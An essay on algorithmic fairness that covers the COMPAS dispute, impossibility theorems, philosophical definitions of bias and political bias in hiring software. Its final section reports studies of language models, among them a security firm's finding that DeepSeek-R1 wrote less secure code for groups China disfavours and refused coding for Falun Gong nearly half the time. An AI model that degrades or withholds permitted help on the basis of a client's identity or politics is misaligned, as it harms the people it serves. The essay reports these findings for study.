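COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers past arrests, work, housing and drug use, among other things, but not race. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted scores above 4 as high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

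Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races, because roughly the same share of black and white defendants with that score went on to reoffend. Both sides had counted correctly, but ProPublica had looked at the defendants who did not reoffend and compared what share of each race had received a high-risk score. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend will care most about ProPublica's figure, but a judge who has to interpret a score needs Northpointe's.

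Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two figures depend on each other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Northpointe's measure was the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program labelled low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labelled high risk.

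The formula comes from counting people. The program labels a share (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders high-risk. For each of these correct labels, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk labels. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk labels by the number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the program might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

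| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A high-risk label is right 80% of the time in each group, and the program misses a fifth of the reoffenders in each. Yet someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as someone in group B who will never reoffend. Group A has more reoffenders, so the program gives out more high-risk labels there. That also means more wrong labels, spread among fewer people who will never reoffend.

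Equalising the false positive rates requires giving up something else. If the program labelled another 120 non-reoffenders in group B high risk, both rates would be 20%, but only half of group B's high-risk labels would then be correct. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its high-risk labels correct, the program would have to miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if the scores were equally reliable for both groups and the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The imbalance also appears with a cut-off of 7, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used instead of 4.

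The formula takes the base rates as given, but they may be unreliable. Reoffending in such data usually means a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A program could then meet Northpointe's standard perfectly and still reproduce that difference.

Chouldechova also calculated the effect of unequal error rates when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve an average of 2.4 extra months and those in group B serve 0.6. The 1.8-month difference comes entirely from the groups' different false positive rates.

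Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. First, a given score should correspond to the same actual risk in both groups, which statisticians call calibration. Second, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should be true of people who don't reoffend. All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the program with a judge would not remove the conflict.

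### Are all these measures requirements of fairness?

An algorithm's failure to meet some proposed measures of fairness may not matter if fairness doesn't require them. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examined eleven such measures and argued that ten are not requirements of fairness.

Hedden imagines that each person receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads the marking and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It doesn't use the room in its prediction, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their markings indicate.

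| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 75%, 8 marked 12.5% | 10 marked 60%, 10 marked 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. It is biased against room B by both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, although the base rates are equal. Hedden thinks the program is obviously fair, so equal error rates and equally reliable labels can't be necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only one of these criteria that the example doesn't rule out, since a score of 60% means a 60% chance in either room. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure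 of fairness.

The example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. It doesn't show that they are acceptable in a criminal court, because race has affected people's schooling, income and contact with the police, whereas the rooms in the example affected nothing. Hedden accepts that the cases differ and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that goes further, holding that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. If so, fairness might require equal false positive rates in court but not in predicting coin flips.

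Calibration is also a disputed standard. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration has to mean unfair bias. Suppose a manager rates some applicants "promising," and the rating turns out to be right for 70% of those from one university and 60% of those from another. Few people would call the manager unfair on that evidence alone.

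Even if calibration is the only statistical requirement, it can conflict with a rule against using group membership. Hedden changes the example so that the coins have no markings, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The scores can be calibrated within each room only if the program uses the room, which Hedden would then be inclined to allow. In Peters's scholarship example, that would mean letting the program use applicants' politics to predict their success, though the university could still ignore the predictions. Someone who thinks that politics should never affect a student's score would give up calibration instead, and arithmetic alone can't settle which requirement to drop.

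### A loan and a theory of justice

People can also agree on every figure and still disagree about bias because they have different views of justice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper about this problem, starts with the example of a bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan. The program approves members of an ethnic minority less often than members of the majority. The gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. But members of the minority have worse records because others have discriminated against them at school, at work and in housing, so they really are less likely to repay.

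Some would call the program unbiased because it estimates repayment correctly, while others would call it biased because it turns past injustice into a further disadvantage.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* distinguishes descriptive from normative bias. An algorithm is descriptively biased if it predicts more accurately for some groups than for others. It is also normatively biased if that difference makes it wrong, in at least one respect, to use the algorithm on everyone. People who accuse an algorithm of bias usually mean the normative sense. They are making a moral demand that someone repair the algorithm, restrict its use or compensate its victims.

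The authors then argue that anyone who uses public pressure or power to press a moral demand must be able to justify it publicly, meaning that nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are pushing people around, much as if they demanded that everyone keep the Sabbath. The requirement covers laws, official guidelines and protests, and even someone who corners a technology executive in a restaurant. It doesn't cover a discussion in a philosophy class, or an executive who withdraws her own company's program because she thinks it is biased.

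A medical example shows how much this excludes. Trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, among the patients they screen. A program would detect 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else, so all groups would gain, but unequally. Strict egalitarians, who consider any inequality wrong overall, would reject the program. Moderate egalitarians would use it but feel obliged to close the gap. People who think justice requires only that everyone have enough would probably find nothing wrong with 97%. Libertarians, who object only to distributions that result from force, theft or deception, would not complain either. Since the program is unobjectionable under at least one reasonable view, public bodies and campaigners should not call it biased.

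If the algorithm detected only 89% of cases in the disadvantaged group, every theory of justice on the list would condemn it, because patients in that group would get worse care than they do now. Libertarians would call this deception, since patients expect at least the normal standard of care from a doctor.

People can also contribute to an injustice without doing anything wrong. The paper's example is Taylor Swift, whose ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities in a society that favours white, conventionally good-looking people. It would be strange to conclude that she shouldn't sell tickets. If few members of a minority attend eye screening because they can't afford time off work, a clinic with a better detection program may increase the gap in treatment. Reasonable people can still deny that the clinic is responsible for fixing the labour market.

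Under the resulting definition, an algorithm is biased against a group if and only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates distributive justice under the most permissive reasonable theory, and nobody can reasonably deny that the violation involves its users neglecting their responsibilities.

### Who counts as reasonable?

This definition has little content until someone decides which theories of justice are reasonable. The authors count a disagreement as reasonable only if it would persist between decent people who had equally good evidence and made no mistakes in reasoning. Without that restriction, anyone with an unfounded view could veto any accusation. The authors think that some vaccine mandates, some carbon taxes and the teaching of evolution are publicly justifiable under this standard, because opponents must have made a mistake or lack some evidence.

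The definition's results depend mostly on which views count as reasonable. Suppose a private employer's program rejects black applicants who have the same qualifications as successful white ones. Some libertarians see nothing wrong with private discrimination, and if their view were reasonable, nobody could publicly accuse the program of bias. The paper avoids this result by arguing that the view is unreasonable, since discrimination disrespects or harms its victims and libertarians have given little reason to think otherwise. That is a good argument, but it is an ordinary argument about justice, of the kind the requirement was supposed to make unnecessary. An egalitarian could try to argue the same way against people who see nothing wrong with the bank. The paper accepts that its definition would become more egalitarian if someone showed the permissive theories to be unreasonable.

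So the disagreement about the bank becomes a disagreement about who is reasonable, and nobody can consult two flawless reasoners to settle it. Each side will judge from its own position. If Kelly is right that people tend to see their opponents as biased, they will also tend to think their opponents have reasoned badly.

Not all philosophers who require public justification reach a permissive standard. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) draws on the philosopher John Rawls and requires some AI systems to be publicly justifiable, but holds that egalitarian norms apply to systems that help shape society's basic institutions.

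The requirement that an algorithm be "less accurate" for the group raises the conflict over COMPAS again. On this definition, a prediction is more accurate the closer it is to "the ground reality". Suppose that 90% of people with a typical majority record repay their loans and 70% of people with a typical minority record do, and the bank's program gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.7. If "the ground reality" means the repayment rate, the distance is zero for both, and the program is not biased, whatever justice requires. If it means what each borrower actually does, the average distance is 0.18 for the majority record and 0.42 for the minority one, only because the minority borrowers are harder to predict. The program then counts as less accurate for the minority, just as Hedden's was for room B. Someone therefore has to choose the measure before applying any theory of justice.

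### Does the burden fall on the right people?

When reasonable people disagree, the least demanding theory applies, so the bank can continue as before. This seems lopsided, because refusing a loan affects an applicant at least as much as an accusation of bias affects a bank, but only the accusation has to be publicly justifiable. An applicant who wanted Parliament to remedy the underlying discrimination would face the same test, since it also applies to laws.

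The authors could reply that permissive theories are not always lenient. Libertarians object to wealth gained through slavery or violence, and to the unequal distribution of tax money. The authors even argue that employers who use irrelevant tests that exclude more members of one group are acting inefficiently, and so breaking their duties to shareholders. That argument would let them condemn quite a few real programs. But it is odd for an applicant's right to complain to depend on what the company owes its shareholders.

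The definition therefore favours existing arrangements, though less than it first appears to. It also has trouble passing its own test, because a government that adopted it would be telling campaigners which accusations they may make, and reasonable people can disagree with that. Benton, for example, argues in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias* that we need an audit of the moral assumptions of the society that builds and uses an algorithm, rather than public reason as such. Agreement on those assumptions is a poor test if they are part of the problem.

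The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would leave the choice to democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. In 2016 Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to decide which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in the areas it chose. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers this unjust but asks how far Amazon is responsible for correcting centuries of injustice, "and who gets to decide?" Scholars can supply a definition of fairness to support almost any answer, but Narayanan thinks even a brilliantly argued definition will meet fierce resistance if the public dislikes it.

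This point is about which standards will last, not which are right. A majority can support discrimination, and Narayanan acknowledges that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, so a public debate might leave Amazon's map unchanged. Democratic choice still has one clear advantage over leaving the matter to a company's engineers, because people who lose the argument can reopen it.

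### Stating the norm

Researchers have to publish before society agrees on a standard. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Su Lin Blodgett and three colleagues ask them only to state which harm they mean and the values by which they consider it a harm. This is a much weaker requirement than public justification, since a researcher can meet it by stating values that many readers reject.

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 32% had no apparent normative motive, often because they dealt only with how well a system performed. Other papers measured something other than the harm they gave as their motivation. Thirty mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

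One of their examples is software that detects offensive posts. Some of these programs rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. A researcher could report only the difference in performance. But blogs and social networks that rely on the software might delete more of these speakers' posts, speakers might have to change how they write to avoid deletion, and the ratings could reinforce a long-standing view of the dialect as bad English. These harms call for different measurements, because counting deleted posts, for instance, would miss people who had already changed how they write.

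The recommendations are not neutral themselves. Researchers who follow them would examine how language helps maintain social hierarchies and question the power technologists have over the communities their systems affect. A libertarian might not share those concerns, but one who knows why a researcher counted deleted posts can reject the reason and still use the count. That is harder to do with a paper that reports only "racial bias".

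### Replacing the word

Two papers from 2026 propose a different question. Murray-Rust and colleagues want people to ask where a language model is "spoken from" rather than whether it is biased. They borrow the idea of positionality from feminist philosophy, in which researchers describe their social position so that readers can take it into account. A model's position builds up in layers, from the texts that developers collect, through training and the company's instructions, to the conversation with a particular user. At each layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the position of the people who made it, the behaviour those people intended and the behaviour that resulted.

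Developers filtered C4, a large collection of web text, to remove harmful material, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Looking at the layers separately helps locate the problem, which an overall bias score for the finished model would not do. But the problem can also be described as a bias, because the filter departed systematically from what its makers intended.

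In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) would replace the "single axis of bias" with a map of a model's commitments about justice. The map would show, for example, whose welfare the model gives weight to, whether it protects liberty even when this reduces total welfare, and whether it favors equal outcomes, fair procedures or a guaranteed minimum. A user would learn much more from this map than from a single score. Two models could both get a middling bias score, one because it always recommends compromise and the other because it is strictly egalitarian about healthcare and libertarian about taxes.

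Neuman bases the proposal on the claim that every accusation of bias invokes some view of justice. That is too strong, because statistical bias, such as that of a pollster who calls only at midday, involves no view of justice. The claim is much closer to true for accusations that a system treats people badly.

Neuman also suggests testing models on invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, described only by facts such as their population size, income and health. If a model chooses differently when the tester substitutes the names of familiar groups and changes nothing else, it is responding to the names. This is a good test, but it is a test for bias, because it checks whether the model's choices depart from the standard that names alone should make no difference.

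### What would be lost without "bias"?

"Position" and "commitment" describe a system but don't imply that anything is wrong with it. A bank could publish a full account of its program's position on lending and still refuse the same applicants. The applicants would know more about why, but they would still need a way to say that the bank was wrong to refuse them.

The word "bias" has also helped get companies and public bodies to act. Narayanan, a former member of the algorithmic fairness movement who now criticises it, thinks the movement succeeded partly because discrimination provokes a quick moral response and is already illegal in many settings. Public scrutiny and legal pressure helped bring about several changes. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening program that was biased against women, and British police altered a risk-assessment tool over concerns that it singled out people from poorer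 neighbourhoods. Campaigns that used the word "positionality" instead of "bias" would probably have had less effect.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* warns that if people come to hear "bias" as a neutral term, a strong social norm against discrimination may weaken. This is a reason not to use the word loosely, and also not to drop it. If researchers call every statistical difference a bias, readers may assume that each one is an injustice or stop taking the word seriously.

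Sometimes, though, "bias" is the wrong complaint. When journalists tested a program that assesses job applicants from videos, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. People can object to that without a theory of justice. Narayanan points out that companies selling such tools advertise that they have passed bias audits but have not, to his knowledge, let independent auditors check whether the tools can predict who will do a job well. A tool that scored applicants by their bookshelves could pass an audit for racial bias if bookshelves were equally common in every racial group.

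## When does an AI system treat people unfairly because of their politics?

Research on unfair algorithms has mostly dealt with race and gender. Peters argues that software can wrong people because of their politics in many of the same ways. Peters also thinks that because people disapprove of political bias less than racial or gender bias, it is more likely to get into a program and harder to notice once there.

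### How software can tell

Few job applicants state on their CV how they vote, but many CVs contain clues, such as campaign work. Peters also lists weaker clues from American research: liberals more often study philosophy, work in universities and live in cities, while conservatives more often study economics, run businesses and live in the country. About 43% of American recruiters look at applicants' social media, where a "Black Lives Matter" hashtag or a "Choose Life" sign is a much stronger clue. A program that learns from the same material can use any of these clues as a proxy for political views.

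Applicants can leave the campaigning off their applications, but this protects them less than it used to. Algorithms can infer people's politics from what they have "liked" on Facebook, even if none of it is political. In a study by Kosinski that Peters cites, a facial-recognition algorithm was shown pairs of photographs, one of a liberal and one of a conservative, and correctly told them apart 72% of the time. Human judges were right 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Sorting a pair is easier than classifying one person, so an employer who used the algorithm on individual applicants would misclassify many of them, and those people could still be treated unfairly.

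Language models also pick up party differences. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by sitting American politicians. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and the paper found a single direction in the numbers at layer 18 that separates the parties. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, their positions along that direction would correctly show which is which about 94.5% of the time. The figure would surely be lower for job applications, which mention politics far less than politicians' tweets do.

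### Three routes into a hiring program

Suppose two equally qualified accountants apply for a job. One has campaigned for a socialist party, and the other ran a conservative student club.

Recruiters can introduce prejudice through their labels, even if they never notice it in themselves. A program trained on their labels would score the socialist lower if the firm leaned right, and the conservative lower if it leaned left.

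An unrepresentative sample can have a similar effect even if every label is correct. Peters imagines a program for AI jobs that learns only from Silicon Valley, where conservatives and the radical left are both scarce, and so gives both lower scores. Scarcity alone doesn't cause this. If 900 liberals and 100 conservatives applied to a firm and it hired a tenth of each group, a program trained on those decisions would have no basis for preferring liberals. But it could mark conservatives down if it looked for people who resemble the current staff. Suppose conservatives are 40% of the workforce but 10% of the firm's engineers. A non-conservative is then six times as likely as a conservative to be one of those engineers, and the program will count conservatism against an applicant.

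Very small samples can also lead to unfair treatment. If a firm hires one applicant in ten regardless of politics, and only five socialists have ever applied, there is a 59% chance that it hired none of them. A program that ignores the sample size could then rate socialists as unsuitable.

Another of Peters's examples seems mistaken. Marxists are rare among American professors (under 18%), so Peters suggests that a program for spotting academics might misclassify Marxist ones. But the relevant comparison is with everyone else, and Marxists are probably more common among academics. A program that used Marxism as a clue might well overestimate how likely a Marxist is to be an academic.

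The remaining source of unfairness is an accurate record of an unequal world. Suppose a firm uses a program to predict which applicants will stay for five years. Its records correctly show that socialists leave early, because managers pass them over for promotion. At another firm, conservatives leave early because their colleagues shun them. A program trained on either firm's records would make good predictions, but it would turn away applicants who share the politics of employees the firm treated badly.

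Peters calls this sort of output biased, arguing that people would call the scholarship program unfair if it had marked down women, rather than liberals, based on accurate records. This argument is persuasive only if politics is enough like gender, which some people would deny.

### Why weaker norms would matter

Peters's central claim is that social norms in democracies allow a good deal of hostility between political opponents. Some of this hostility is useful, because it gets people to vote and gives the powerless a way to fight back. Hardly anyone would defend racial hostility on those grounds. Peters thinks political hostility spills over into decisions where most people believe politics shouldn't count, such as hiring and the review of academic papers.

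The people who label data and build programs have political views. If a norm against racism makes them check for racial bias, and no comparable norm makes them check for political bias, more political bias will get through. Even when somebody notices it, people who dislike its victims may not want it fixed.

A program could also learn to penalise people for wearing glasses or having ginger hair, which the law doesn't protect either. Peters replies that society isn't deeply divided between people who wear glasses and people who don't, so there is far less prejudice against glasses wearers for a program to learn.

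The main evidence comes from Iyengar and Westwood's *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015). In July 2012, they gave about 2,000 American adults two short association tests, one on party and one on race. Participants sorted words and pictures as fast as they could. In some rounds, Democratic symbols went with good words such as "wonderful" and "superb", and in others Republican symbols did. People respond faster when they already associate the paired items, so a Republican should be quicker when Republican symbols go with the good words. The score is the difference in average response time between the two kinds of round, divided by the standard deviation of the response times, and can range from −2 to 2.

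| Test | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Party (positive favours Republicans) | Republicans | 0.27 |
| | Democrats | −0.23 |
| | Independents | −0.02 |
| Race (positive favours white people) | White | 0.16 |
| | African American | −0.09 |

The standardised gap between Republicans and Democrats was 0.95, compared with 0.61 between white and black participants. Iyengar and Westwood conclude that party divides Americans more than race does. But a gap between groups measures division, not prejudice. If every American, black and white, had the same negative association with black people, the racial gap would be zero. The averages within each group are better evidence for Peters's claim, since Republicans and Democrats each favoured their own party more strongly than white participants favoured their own race.

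Sorting pictures quickly is very different from rejecting an applicant. In a second experiment, Iyengar and Westwood asked 1,021 people to award a scholarship to one of two school-leavers based on short CVs. Each CV gave a grade average of 3.5 or 4.0 and a list of activities. In the party version, one student was president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans. In the race version, names and activities suggested that one student was white and the other black.

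About 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans chose the student from their own party. Grades made no significant difference. When the Republican had the better grades, a Democrat still had only a 30% chance of choosing him. For Republicans considering a better-qualified Democrat, the paper prints 15%, which must be an error because the confidence interval beside it runs from 16% to 35%. In the race version, 73% of African Americans and 56% of white participants chose the black student.

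This is strong evidence that a single line on a CV can outweigh grades. The comparison with race is weaker. The white student was president of a Future Investment Banker Club, which may have put some people off for reasons unconnected with race. People who know that racism is shameful may also discriminate less in a survey than they would at work. Peters could accept that, since it would show that the norm against racism affects behaviour, but then we can't tell from the experiment how much racial prejudice real recruiters pass on to software. The Polarization Research Lab also points out in a summary of the study that party, unlike race, has to be disclosed, so it matters how often people reveal their party in ordinary life.

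Peters also cites evidence that people discriminate by politics at work. Roth and colleagues found that political similarity affected ratings of job applicants even when raters had information about qualifications, and in several surveys many academics said they were willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing views.

But strong prejudice among recruiters doesn't always produce a biased program, because there is political prejudice against both parties. Suppose recruiters choose between a Democrat and a Republican with equal qualifications, and 80% of each party's recruiters choose the candidate from their own party, as in the scholarship experiment.

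| Share of recruiters who are Democrats | Chance that the Democrat gets the job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 74% |

If a firm's recruiters are evenly divided between the parties, their prejudices cancel out, and a program trained on all their decisions together would not learn to favor either party. Racial prejudice is less likely to cancel out where most recruiters belong to the same race. So Peters's conclusion that political bias is more likely than racial bias to enter software seems right for workplaces where one party dominates, but doubtful as a general claim.

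There is also some reason to doubt that people tolerate bias whenever it hurts their opponents. The researchers behind *When do we care about political neutrality?* asked liberals and conservatives about alleged actions by Facebook workers against conservatives. If the allegations were true, 92% of conservatives considered this political bias, and so did 65% of liberals. Of those liberals, 76% thought Facebook should change its algorithm. That makes about half of all the liberals in the study, which is fewer than one would hope but a good many more than Peters's argument might suggest. (It costs nothing to say so in a survey, of course.)

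### Does it matter that people choose their politics?

Peters considers the objection that political discrimination is less serious than racial discrimination because people can change their politics but usually can't change their race. Peters answers that political orientation is partly inherited and that race and gender are sometimes a matter of choice. Both points may be true, but they make the case against political discrimination depend on how much of a person's politics is genetic, and it would be strange if someone's right to fair treatment depended on that.

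Discrimination laws commonly protect religion, even though people can and do convert, because it would be wrong to make people abandon their faith to earn a living. Much the same applies to lawful political activity, which a democracy needs some of its citizens to take part in.

Choice does make one difference, which is that it is fair to criticise somebody for holding a political view that judges other people, for example that some of them deserve fewer rights. Peters accepts this. But criticising an accountant's political views is different from refusing to let them work as an accountant.

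### When is politics relevant to a job?

Peters limits the charge of bias to settings where political orientation "should be irrelevant", so applying it requires deciding which settings those are. Political orientation is clearly relevant when a party hires an organiser, but other employers may also have reason to consider it. If someone who publicly maintains that one race is inferior applies to manage a racially mixed team, the employer may have reason to reject them, because the view is some evidence of how they would treat the staff.

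An applicant's politics aren't relevant to a job just because they predict success in it. The hard cases are those in which politics predicts success only because other people are hostile. Peters discusses a conservative who applies to be chief executive of an AI company in Silicon Valley. A defender of a program that gave this applicant a low score could say that the score is realistic because the staff would resent a conservative boss. The score may be realistic, but the same reasoning would once have kept women from managing men who resented them, and it would justify any prejudice that enough employees shared.

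None of this settles which views an employer may consider and which it must ignore. Peters admits that any line drawn on the spectrum from moderate to extreme views can look arbitrary, and that people's ideas of where to draw it change over time.

### If the norm is weak, what has the program violated?

Peters defines political bias as a violation of a moral or social standard, then argues that social norms against such bias are weak. In a place where nobody minded political discrimination, a program that practised it would not violate any social standard.

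The law provides a standard in only some places. According to Peters, political belief is a protected characteristic in Germany and the EU, but private employers in some American states may reject applicants for it. A hiring program that does so could therefore be illegal in Germany but legal in those states.

The case that political bias is unfair therefore has to rest mainly on the moral standard. A moral standard can be valid even where people ignore it, as the one against racial discrimination was when many governments enforced such discrimination. The argument for it here is that employers shouldn't damage people's careers for taking part in politics when their politics has no bearing on the work. A libertarian might answer that employers may hire whom they like. Even then, an employer that promises to choose the best-qualified applicant has set a standard for itself, and a program that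 rejects the better accountant for having run a conservative club departs from it.

### Would biased software change people's politics?

In *Algorithmic Political Bias* (2022), Ulrik Franke worries that software that sorts applicants into liberals and conservatives could affect the rest of the electorate. He draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that people often come to fit the categories in which others place them. If a recognisable position helps someone get a scholarship or a job, undecided people have a reason to adopt one and stick to it. Franke considers this harmful because no party stands for everything worth pursuing, and countries benefit from voters who change sides and correct each party's excesses.

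Peters replied in *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization* (2022). One difficulty for Franke is that voting is secret. People can act conservative for an employer and still vote for the left, so the software would have to change how they see themselves, not just what they display. Peters suggests a way this might happen, drawing on experiments by Summers and colleagues. People who saw an advertisement for a sophisticated watch rated themselves as more sophisticated if they believed an algorithm had chosen it for them because of their browsing. An advertisement for a green product had a similar effect on how green people felt. If a website recommends articles to someone because it presumes they are liberal, that person might likewise feel more liberal, although Summers and colleagues didn't test this.

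Peters first supports Franke's argument, then argues that the effect could be the opposite. Hacking also described people who resist a label by changing so that it no longer fits. Job applicants who don't know which way the next employer's software leans would be safest with no clear politics, so fear of bias could make people less partisan.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people can guess the direction of the bias. If every large employer in a town favours one party, the cautious choice is to join it, but if employers differ, it is safer to keep quiet. Peters says only experiments can show which effect is greater overall, but still considers algorithmic political bias a serious wrong. Even the quieter outcome seems to be little benefit, since an accountant who gives up campaigning for fear of a hiring program may be less polarised but has also lost some political freedom.

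### Experiments on language models

Peters wrote before chatbots were widespread and had hypothetical hiring programs in mind. There is still little direct evidence on whether language models treat job applicants differently because of their party. NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* describes a study of CVs that included political affiliation. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, mostly left it out when summarising a CV, while Anthropic's Claude was more likely to keep it in. An employer who read only the summary would therefore be more likely to learn an applicant's politics if Claude had written it. One of the anti-bias instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) lists political orientation alongside race and gender, so some researchers at least consider political bias worth guarding against.

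Peters may be right that a weak norm allows political bias, but results for other traits suggest that a strong norm would not necessarily remove it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 models and 177 occupations. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates, even though norms and laws condemn discrimination on all three grounds.

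Some of the clearest evidence of unequal help concerns groups that a government disapproves of. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to write code for 50 tasks. It varied only a phrase about the client, such as "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that China bans. Another language model graded the code for security flaws, and its grades matched a human grader's about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 replies.

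When prompts contained no politically sensitive phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western model. The figure was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, so 68 of 250 replies contained vulnerable code, compared with about 48 expected at the 19% rate. It tried 121 combinations of phrases, and a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, although it also reports significantly worse code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong. More strikingly, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after planning the whole answer, while Western models almost always complied.

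CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate these groups with bad things in general. Being Tibetan or Uyghur is not a political orientation, so some of these results fit Peters's definition poorly. But the client's identity was irrelevant to the coding task, and a website that leaks its users' passwords harms them whatever caused the flaw.

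Political parties also get unequal service, at least in translation. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predict texts from different parties. Their main measure is perplexity:

Perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

P is the probability the model gives to a text, and L is the number of word-pieces in it. If a text has two pieces, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, then P is 1/64 and the perplexity is 2³ = 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely pieces.

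Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how well models predicted their manifestos in ten languages, using a related measure that adjusts for length. The family whose texts a model predicted best got four points and the worst got none, so each family would average 2 if the model predicted them all equally well. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives scored above 2 in every model, so the models didn't simply predict left-wing texts better.

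Lerner and Yvon hold that a fair model would predict every party's text equally well, which is a questionable norm because a party with unusual ideas or an odd style ought to be harder to predict. Their stronger point is that higher perplexity goes with worse translation. In earlier work on speeches in the European Parliament, they found that models translated the traditional left and right better than the radical left, the far right and the greens. Voters who rely on these translations get a poorer version of what some of their representatives said, and most people would accept equal quality for every member as a standard. The pattern was nearly the same before and after the models' post-training, which suggests that it comes from the text they were first trained on.

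Models' emotional associations with political parties differ from people's. In the word-association tests of *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), people linked anger, fear and disgust mainly with Republicans, and trust with Democrats. Three models showed much weaker emotional associations overall and linked trust more with Republicans. But models can still stereotype. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models to predict how Democrats and Republicans would answer survey questions, and most exaggerated the real differences even more than people do. A recruiter who asked such a model what a Young Republican is like would probably get an exaggerated description.

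Chatbots also give different answers to users with different politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares models' answers to political questions with and without a short biography of the user. In every model, the user's stated ideology shifted the answers more than any other detail, while race, gender, age and education had small and uneven effects. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that models rarely declined political requests, whoever was asking.

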